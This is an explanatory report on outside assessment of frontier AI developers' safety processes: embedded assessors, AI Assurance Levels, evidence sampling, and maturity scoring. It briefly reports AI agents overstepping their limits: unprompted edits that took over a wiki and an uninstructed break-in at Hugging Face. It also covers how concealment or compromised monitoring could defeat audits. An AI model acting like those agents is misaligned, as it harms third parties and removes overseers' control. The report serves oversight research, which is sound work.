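# Confidential assessment and staged disclosure of frontier AI developers' safety processes

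## What a confidential safety assessment is and who carries them out

In a confidential safety assessment, people from outside a frontier AI developer examine how it manages the risks of its models. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developer shows the assessors information it has not published, and the two sides agree on what the assessors may later report, to whom and when. The practice is new. Before the autumn of 2026, outsiders mostly tested models, often for a few days shortly before release. By mid-October of that year, a small outside team had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic.

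### Processes, models and published documents

Such an assessment examines safety processes, the repeatable procedures by which a developer finds, judges and reduces risk, such as testing before release and incident response. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, offered a comparison to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*: independent laboratories test the batteries in a vacuum cleaner so that it will not catch fire. If the manufacturer sends every new battery design to such a laboratory, holds back the ones that fail, and keeps a log of overheating complaints that an employee is assigned to read, that routine is a safety process. One battery passing a test is weak evidence that the routine exists. Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that commit them to testing for certain risks and taking certain actions at each level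 of risk. Safety processes are how they keep those commitments.

An assessment of processes is easily confused with two more familiar kinds of work, one of which is testing a model. Researchers give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats such tests as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

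In the other kind of assessment, a rater judges a company from its published documents and sometimes a questionnaire. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), for example, OpenAI states that government institutes and several independent laboratories tested its o3 model before release. A rater cannot tell from that answer how much the testers saw.

An assessor of processes can ask to see the incident log, or ask staff whether they followed the framework's rules when doing so was inconvenient. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic said the aim was to "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments" and to find blind spots. Assessors with inside access may well test models too, but a model's test results don't by themselves show how careful the company is, because a careless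 company can get a well-behaved model by luck, and a bad model can come from a careful company that then catches the problem.

### Why neither full publication nor full secrecy works

Confidential assessments are needed because developers cannot publish everything. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says that some information would help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of training and computing power, is a trade secret. A record of which safeguards failed in testing, for example, is among the most useful things an assessor could read, but it is also useful to an attacker until the company fixes the failures. Anthropic protects trade secrets even from its embedded assessors. By default, it withholds the architecture of its models from them because they may also work for other companies.

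A developer also cannot simply publish the safety material and withhold the commercial material, because the two overlap. Information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA).

When a company keeps its safety processes fully secret, everyone else has only its word that they work. Customers, businesses and governments have to trust what the laboratories say about their own tests, as Kahn put it, and no one compels the companies to report those tests to any particular standard. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand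 His Models*, picked this out as the most telling line in Amodei's essay. Outside researchers discovered, for example, that OpenAI had kept quiet about an episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

Outsiders may be unable to check information even when a developer releases it voluntarily. Late in 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predict text, hoping to contribute to a common measure of progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that the figures come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. Developers have the same problem checking one another. OpenAI said it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by suspending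 training of its most capable models, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

A confidential assessment gives the public an outsider's conclusions about a developer's safety processes without disclosing the material behind them. The public still has to trust the assessor, so how much this helps depends on whether the assessor is competent, saw enough of the material, and was free to report what it found.

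### The parties

Developers hold the information and, for now, decide who can examine it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The testing of OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September 2026 supports his view. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days of testing and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several assessor organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Testing a model is simpler than reviewing a company's processes, so there is no reason to expect a process review to need less time.

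Assessors include non-profits and businesses. The best-known non-profit is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian organisation that measures what AI systems can do and investigates incidents. Transluce, another non-profit, and SecureBio do more specialised work. The largest commercial arrangement is with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Governments also have their own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Both have worked with OpenAI to test its models, as the company describes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

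Few people work in the sector, and its funding is very uneven. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six members. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage founded in January 2026, develops auditing standards but does not conduct audits itself. By its launch, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their partnership, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If they do, they will together invest about $400 million a year, some sixty times AVERI's planned annual budget, but no account of the deal shows how much of that money will go to examining Anthropic.

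An assessor's independence depends partly on who pays for its work. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers under a separate business relationship, and NPR noted that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. METR covers the cost of its own work with Anthropic and takes no payment from AI companies or their staff. But it has disclosed that its access to non-public models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

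On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" assessors. They wrote that, at a minimum, AI developers should not own or govern an assessor or base its pay on what it finds, and that the assessor should have no other significant business with them. METR appears to meet that standard, but Accenture probably does not, based on the facts NPR reported.

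Three other parties receive the results. Company boards can order changes if the assessor's report reaches them unfiltered. Regulators could in principle demand an assessment, though no law required developers to undergo one at the time of NPR's reporting in autumn 2026. The public has the least information and the weakest means of getting more, though some of its members have leverage. Brundage expects corporate customers, insurers and investors to begin asking for audits before they buy, insure or invest.

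### From the September pledges to December 2026

AVERI launched in January with a paper by Brundage and more than 30 other researchers on how independent audits of frontier developers could work. Amodei later called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas of risk, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, as The Decoder reported. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI models, without being told to. The attack made outside scrutiny, until then a policy proposal, a commercial and political problem for the developers.

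Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, asks every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Amodei calls its members embedded evaluators. This report uses the term embedded assessors, meaning outsiders who work inside the developer's premises or systems for a period. Anthropic immediately committed to giving this access, without waiting for others. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the terms Amodei offered: a desk, a badge, a company computer, direct access to employees, and permissions comparable to those of the internal risk teams.

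Anthropic also gave up editorial control over the report. It could still remove sensitive details, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank does not choose its supervisor.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on X the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

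OpenAI published its own principles ten days later, on 22 September. Two definitions in them recur throughout the field, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, sets them out. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test; it should name the risks and conditions it covers, with its assumptions and limits. A safety case assembles such claims into one structured argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and it has to state the uncertainties and the risk that remains. OpenAI wants outsiders to work in four areas:

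- the safety cases themselves, from training through to public release, including whether staff actually followed the conditions in them;
- the safeguards against misuse and against models that overstep their permissions;
- dangerous capabilities, in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement;
- serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

Only the first and last of these clearly reach the company's processes. The other two are largely tests of models and safeguards.

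The principles also differ from the pledge in starting from clearly defined questions that both sides have agreed. They call for access in proportion to those questions, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports. The developer gets time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions. There is a case for limiting the scope, because a team of six cannot look at everything and a reader can check an answer more easily when the question was precise. But an employee can stumble on a problem that nobody thought to ask about, and an assessor with an agreed question and limited access is much less likely to. OpenAI said it wanted assessors to find risks it had missed, and it is not obvious that these terms would let them.

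A week later, on 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new law. Each company agrees to maintain four layers of control: technical and operational controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the internal and external teams and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. The external assessor must judge whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The signatories, including those that had made no pledge of their own, have therefore committed to having their processes assessed. The Accord names no common auditor or single method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and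 leaves standards to regular meetings of the companies. None of the four layers includes publication, so a company could fully comply with a report that only its board reads.

METR's team was working inside Anthropic by 15 October. OpenAI signed its first agreements with embedded assessors on 16 November, but none of them covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi regards this omission as a retreat from Altman's promise. Later that month, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that both auditing and embedded assessors be written into law. OpenAI replied within hours, proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom reported on 1 December that OpenAI's proposal did not specify how this would be enforced or what role governments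 would play. For now, the arrangements depend on developers' voluntary promises.

### The steps of an assessment

The work has seven steps, which overlap in practice. The contract in step 4 must be signed before anyone shares confidential documents. It helps to settle the questions in the first three steps before signing, because an assessor who doesn't yet know what evidence the job requires may find that the contract does not cover that evidence.

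1. Choose which safety processes to examine and what evidence to ask for.
2. Decide how to grade them. A maturity level is a grade for how well established a process is, from absent or improvised up to measured and improved.
3. Work out what the developer will hold back for fear of its rivals, and what the law requires it to report, publish or protect.
4. Agree terms on access, independence and confidentiality. These include what happens to facts that employees mention in conversation, which an assessor may be able to use only with an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that the fact is true.
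5. Write the report. An aggregate report gives findings for a group of companies without attributing them to any one, and its participants may have a silent exit, the right to leave without the public being told. A report on a single company usually needs redactions, and with them a redaction statement: a published note saying whether material was removed and whether its removal affects the conclusions.
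6. Settle who reads the findings and when. Under staged disclosure they go to successive audiences, or out in successive detail, on a schedule or when conditions are met.
7. Judge how much confidence the findings deserve, given the access, time and methods behind them. The grade for this is an assurance level. The scale in the paper that accompanied AVERI's launch begins at Level 1, which resembles the limited outside testing that developers already commission, and ends at Level 4, which would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

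## Choosing what to examine and what evidence to ask for

An assessor can ask whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whether it meets an external standard, or whether the risk remaining after its precautions is acceptable. A developer can do well on one question and badly on another, and each requires different evidence.

Suppose a framework commits the developer to testing every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and requires a named executive to approve the results. An assessor can check whether the developer kept that rule by comparing a complete list of releases with the dated test results and approvals, which takes no knowledge of biology. Checking whether the developer meets an outside standard also takes evidence on anything that the standard requires and the framework leaves out, such as testing models that only the company's own staff use. Judging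 whether the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder. The assessor needs the results of serious attempts to get around the safeguards, and biologists who can say whether the tests measure the right abilities. The assessor also needs a view of how much risk is too much, which no company record can supply.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. A finding of compliance is only as informative as the commitment being checked. In its first framework, OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative", and Anthropic wrote that it "may" ask outside experts for input, which it could not violate whether or not it asked them. The paper suggests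 that reviewers list every commitment that needs a sharper definition, and that companies rewrite optional clauses to state what they will do and under what conditions.

A suitable outside standard is hard to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the paper that accompanied AVERI's launch, says that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for auditing frontier systems, and that existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy, with few rules on its substance.

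It makes sense for a first assessment to start by checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. The rules already exist, the company chose them, and checking compliance exposes the vague ones. But an assessor who checks only compliance could truthfully report that a company followed its rules even if the company was reckless.

### How much of the company to cover

Brundage and colleagues want assessors to judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it. An assessor may examine the flagship product but not an internal research model with wider permissions. The company may change the product after the assessment, such as by giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter. Components that are safe alone may be dangerous together. Finally, a company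 may defend its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so carelessly that a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards.

A small team cannot examine everything, so it also has to consider cost. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three layers of a developer, which are its models, the systems around them (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and its governance (release decisions, escalation, board oversight). Findings about models are the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because the models and the methods of attacking them keep changing. Findings about governance cost the least and stay current longest.

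The comparison is about internal auditors but should also hold for outside ones. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence, as of December 2025, that existing checks covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks, so an outside team with limited time will probably add more by examining release approvals and incident handling than by running another round of model tests.

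### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost and date estimates for the levels are rough and were made in January 2026.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) assessment takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The assessors query several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off, and run their own tests for dangerous capabilities. To learn about the organisation, they read documents the company provides, interview a few key staff, and accept attestations about matters such as training. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They cannot find gaps between the documents and what staff actually do, systems the company has not disclosed, or deliberate concealment. The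 paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples.

An AAL-1 assessment is therefore too weak to establish that a developer follows its framework. Establishing this requires at least an AAL-2 (moderate assurance) assessment, which takes months and costs $1 million or more. The assessors see part of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, past incidents, and unredacted safety cases. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, review release checklists and escalation logs, and ask staff in several departments how the company actually makes decisions. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

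Such a team can find negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas it examines. But it assumes that those areas are typical of the rest and that the company is not deceiving it, so it would miss secret training runs and long-running concealment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which they define in one version as companies that produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year.

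At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead assessor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. The team can inspect the inner workings of every model, reads internal messages about safety, and reviews major training runs and releases as they happen. It also accounts for the company's computing power so that it would detect a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the developer must pay for the assessment. These assessors can find most concealment and corner-cutting, but could miss a sophisticated deception in which someone has compromised the monitoring. METR's embedded team at Anthropic is there continuously and METR covers its own costs, but Anthropic withholds model architecture by default, which would be enough to keep the team's work below AAL-3.

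AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers who suspect the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams work continuously, with unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering, physical tests of sample hardware, and rewards for whistleblowers. They could find even fairly small hidden training runs, though not evasion techniques that nobody has thought of.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for any class of developer, but they ask the leading companies to pilot both. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. They suggest AAL-4 could be used, for example, to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

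The paper proposes giving assessors deep access under tight confidentiality. Assessors might work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, sign non-disclosure agreements, and divide the most sensitive material among themselves. The company should not be able to watch the assessors' tests, or train its models on them without consent. If the company refuses access without adequate justification, the assessors should count the refusal against it.

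The board and relevant executives, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public should get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with the assessors' confirmation that it is fair. The full report also has to list what the assessors left out and why, including any access the company denied. The public summary would ideally include that list too, so that readers can tell whether an area passed or was never examined.

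### Six design questions for a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues, several of them at the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), divide the design of a compliance review into six questions and suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
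| What information do they use? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| How do they assess compliance? | Grade the framework's commitments as written | Use a light set of controls | Use a comprehensive set of controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result to the public, a summary to key stakeholders | A summary to the public, detailed results to key stakeholders |
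| What follows from non-compliance? | No delay to any action | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| When do reviews happen? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports and approval emails, concerns how it carries out those intentions. Operational information comes from watching and questioning people at work, and technical information comes from the models, logs and monitoring systems. A control is a specific measure that the reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, if the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named employees who monitor it and a quarterly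 review of the threats. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls.

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) appear in every column because they know how to review compliance and keep secrets, although they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR have the opposite strengths. The choices also constrain one another. There is little point in hiring an evaluation firm to read organisation charts, or in writing detailed controls if the reviewer won't see evidence about them.

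Homewood and colleagues think both the minimalist and the more ambitious options are feasible for a leading company's first review. But they concede that a reviewer with only structural information may miss failures to comply, which would defeat the purpose of the review. A minimalist review might get a company used to outsiders, but its result would deserve little weight.

A weakness of annual reviews is that staff may behave better when they know the reviewers are coming. Tying reviews to model releases makes this effect useful, because staff are then most careful when the risk is highest. Companies are likely to resist because a review could delay the release.

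### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, gives outsiders a smaller role. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own assessments by rerunning tests, reviewing methods, or checking that the conclusions follow from the results. They can test the developer's safety claims with their own methods. They can also supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The report does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance, and it states that outside assessment can complement internal processes but not replace them. Under its approach, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and give them only the information necessary.

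The Forum has several reasons for caution. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Assessors have no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, so they design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Developers want to protect security details and intellectual property. Thorough replication also takes a lot of time and computing power.

Assessors are still scarce, and these are good reasons to start small but weaker reasons to let the developer decide when and how deeply outsiders look. If an assessor may see only the minimum necessary information, someone has to decide what is necessary before the assessor has seen anything, and the assessor cannot ask for a record that he or she does not know exists. The report describes members' practices as of August 2025, before the broader pledges of September 2026, and does not set a standard.

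### Which evidence a developer can select or stage

Documents are the easiest evidence for a company to select. It writes its policies and formal statements partly for readers like the assessor. The Frontier Model Forum notes that documentation describes how a process is meant to work, which may differ from how it works under stress. Messages staff wrote to one another at the time, such as approval emails and request tickets, are harder to fake, because a forger would have to make many of them consistent with one another. The company can still hand over only the flattering ones, and staff who expect an outside reader may move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

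A developer can influence what assessors hear in interviews by choosing who speaks and preparing them. Even unprepared employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, profit from the company's success, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. But some employees tell reviewers about problems they never raised with senior management, according to research that Homewood and colleagues cite. Assessors can improve their chances of hearing about such problems by choosing the interviewees themselves, talking to them in private, and asking two people separately about the same decision.

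Logs are harder to fake because machines write them in large numbers as events happen, but a company can switch logging off or supply an edited extract. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, grades evidence by who produced it and whether anyone could detect tampering. An agent's own account of its actions gets the lowest grade, and unsigned logs from the provider get the next lowest. The evidence as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on.

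Assessors with access to a system can produce evidence themselves. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which allows queries, from white-box access, which adds the model's weights and internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, data and internal test results. A developer cannot easily script a model's answers to questions the developer hasn't seen, but it can choose which model to provide and may pick its best-behaved one. Outside-the-box access matters most for a review of processes, and the developer can also select which of those materials to share.

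Repeating the developer's own tests gives the developer the least room to influence the findings, provided that the assessors choose which tests to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a threshold. They often struggle to get a near-identical version of the model and the exact original prompts, and a model's outputs vary from run to run, so a modest discrepancy is not evidence of dishonesty. A successful repeat confirms the result but doesn't show whether the developer waited for it before releasing the model. To establish that, assessors need dated records and accounts from the people who made the decision.

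### Sampling and completeness

Assessors rarely have time to read every record, so they read a sample. They should draw it themselves, at random, from a list of all the cases. If the company picks the cases, assessors can't use them to judge the rest.

Suppose a developer made 400 release decisions, counting minor updates, and broke a rule in 20 of them (5%). An assessor draws 30 decisions at random. The chance that the first broke no rule is 380/400, the chance that the next also broke none is 379/399, and so on. Multiplying the thirty fractions gives about 0.20, so the assessor will miss every breach about one time in five. A sample of 55 would bring that chance just below 5%. Rarer breaches are much easier to miss. If only four of the 400 decisions broke the rule, a sample of 30 would miss all four 73% of the time.

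A clean sample therefore supports only a limited claim. After finding no breaches in 30 decisions, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 37 of the 400, or about 9%, broke the rule. A report should state that limit, because "we found no breaches" sounds much stronger.

Where a single breach could be catastrophic, it makes more sense to examine every high-stakes decision, such as each flagship model release, and sample only the routine ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar mixture for a different kind of audit. Auditors can use their judgement to decline some cases, but a policy may also require them to audit a number of randomly chosen ones to give a minimum statistical guarantee.

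This arithmetic assumes that the list of 400 decisions is complete. If the 20 breaches were never listed, an assessor could read all 380 remaining decisions and find nothing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an unlogged action leaves no gap in the sequence, so the company's log alone can't show whether the list is complete. It proposes routing every external action of an AI system through a checkpoint that records the action before carrying it out. The equivalent for release decisions would be software that blocks a model's publication until someone has entered the approval.

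Without such a checkpoint, assessors need records that the company does not write, because the company's own records alone cannot rule out an unrecorded breach. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) borrows a method from financial auditing, in which auditors compare a company's books with independent sources. They trace entries in the books to outside sources to test whether the recorded events happened, and trace outside sources back to the books to test whether the company left anything out. An assessor of release decisions could collect the dates on which customers gained access to each new model version, then look for a recorded decision behind each date.

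Customers have no evidence of models that only staff use. For these models, Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for the company's computing power to see whether it could have built a significant system that the assessors never saw. They also suggest giving employees protected ways to report omissions. They treat completeness as an unsolved problem for AAL-3 and AAL-4, because someone can disable a safety feature or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick while leaving little evidence.

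Many gaps will have more ordinary causes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of accounting tasks for testing AI systems, notes that in real audits, files from clients and third parties may contain errors or omit essential information. The auditor has to work out what is missing, ask for it and follow up. An assessor of safety processes should do the same and keep a dated record of every request and reply, because evidence can arrive late, as transcripts did in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

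## Scoring the maturity of a safety process

Once assessors have gathered their evidence, they have to judge how well established each process is. They assign a maturity level because a yes or no answer would leave out too much. For example, two developers could both truthfully say that they respond to incidents, even if one's engineers handled two emergencies well by improvising and the other's rehearse a written procedure every few months. Maturity levels come from software engineering, where people have used them since the late 1980s and have had time to learn their limits.

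### The Capability Maturity Model

The United States government wanted a way to judge the contractors who wrote its software. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the Department of Defense funds, developed one. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) set it out in *Capability Maturity Model for Software*. It has five levels:

1. Initial: staff improvise, and projects succeed through individual talent and effort.
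2. Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and function, so a team can repeat what worked on a similar project.
3. Defined: the organisation has one documented standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it.
4. Managed: staff measure the process and the product in detail and use the figures to keep both within limits.
5. Optimizing: staff use those figures, and trials of new methods, to keep improving the process.

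The levels follow this order because a company will struggle to standardise a practice that its teams abandon whenever a deadline approaches, and nobody can sensibly compare figures from teams that all work differently. Each level above the first therefore has its own list of areas to master, 18 in all. Level 2 covers basics such as planning and version tracking, and Level 3 adds training and peer review.

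The institute later merged this model with several related ones to make Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which the professional association ISACA now runs. CMMI keeps the same five levels but renames some of them. "Managed" was Level 4 in the old model and is Level 2 in CMMI, so the number is safer to quote than the name.

A company gets an official level only through a formal appraisal. Under the method that companies used for most of the 2010s, a certified lead appraiser and at least three other trained people examined a selection of projects. For each practice, they looked for artefacts, such as plans, logs and review minutes, and affirmations, which are statements from the people who do the work. They marked the practice as fully, largely, partially or not implemented, and the whole team had to agree on the mark. An area passed only if the team judged that the company had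 met all of the area's goals. Before settling the ratings, the appraisers showed their preliminary findings to the staff they had interviewed, who could point to evidence the team had missed. A rating lasted three years. Version 2.0, released in 2018, introduced random selection of projects, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best ones.

Most of this procedure would suit an assessor of AI safety processes, but the three-year rating would last too long, because a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

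### One level or a profile

CMMI results come in two forms. In the staged form, the whole organisation gets one level, and it must satisfy every area at that level and the levels below. The 2010 edition for product development, version 1.3, has seven areas at Level 2 and eleven more at Level 3. A company that satisfies all but one of those eighteen areas is at Level 2 if the one it fails is a Level 3 area. If it fails a Level 2 area, it is at Level 1, the same as a company that satisfies none.

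In the continuous form, each area gets its own grade, and the result is a profile. The profile might show that a company is strong in planning but weak in managing its suppliers.

The single level suits a buyer who needs a minimum standard for a contract and has no time to study each bidder. It also stops a company from making up for a neglected area by doing well in another. But a manager deciding what to fix needs the profile, and so does anyone tracking a company's progress, because a company can improve in sixteen areas without its level changing.

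### Whether higher levels went with better results

The early evidence was very favourable but rather weak. *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues, 1994) reported figures from 13 organisations using the model. The median gain in productivity was 35% a year, the median fall in defects reported after release was 39% a year, and the median return was about five dollars for every dollar spent. But the organisations had volunteered, and companies whose efforts had failed had little reason to do so. Only a handful of organisations supplied each figure, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also worked at the institute that created the model.

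Clark (2000), in *Quantifying the Effects of Process Improvement on Effort*, used a larger sample of 161 projects and tried to separate the effect of maturity from other influences on cost. He found that a project one maturity level higher took 4% to 11% less effort. This benefit is much smaller, and more plausible, than the 1994 figures suggest.

Two later studies looked at quality. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, examined 30 products from one large firm and found that higher maturity was associated with better quality. Higher maturity also required extra work, but the better quality saved more time and effort than that work required. For safety, it matters more whether mature processes prevent serious defects or only easy ones. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) studied this in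 *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, using 7,545 defects from projects at a major software firm. Severe defects were less likely at higher levels of maturity. The benefit was larger for big or complex systems and smaller when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete.

None of these studies was an experiment, so good managers may have produced both the higher maturity levels and the better software. The finding about unclear requirements might also mean that mature processes help frontier developers less than they helped software contractors, since no AI developer can write a complete specification of how its model should behave. This would be hard to check, because researchers could count thousands of software defects, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers, and the incidents they most need to prevent are rare.

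### How outsiders have rated AI developers

Outsiders have so far rated AI developers mainly from public documents, which is very different from a CMMI appraisal. Three ratings from the past year or so show how much the result depends on what the raters chose to examine.

The narrowest scoring scheme comes from GuideLight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley. In August 2026 it graded five companies from 0 to 5 on six practices for keeping control of their models. These include monitoring what models do inside the company, halting them after a surge in flagged behaviour, and accepting independent checks, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026). GuideLight used only public material.

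Another rating covers what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a risk management non-profit. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. Each criterion gets one of seven scores between 0% and 100%. A company gets 10% for barely mentioning a practice, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 90% for a comprehensive one. Companies score lower for tentative wording such as "we may consider" than for commitments such as "we will".

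The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff compiled evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

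The table gives the overall results for the five companies that appear in all three ratings. GuideLight's letter grades are as La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta* reported them.

| Company | GuideLight: control practices | Stelling and colleagues: framework commitments | Future of Life Institute: wider safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | C |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | D+ | 20% | C |
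| Meta | F | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | D- | 16% | F |

Every rater puts Anthropic and OpenAI at the top but gives them mediocre marks. In the SaferAI study of twelve companies, the median score was 18% and the lowest was Cohere's 8%. In the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

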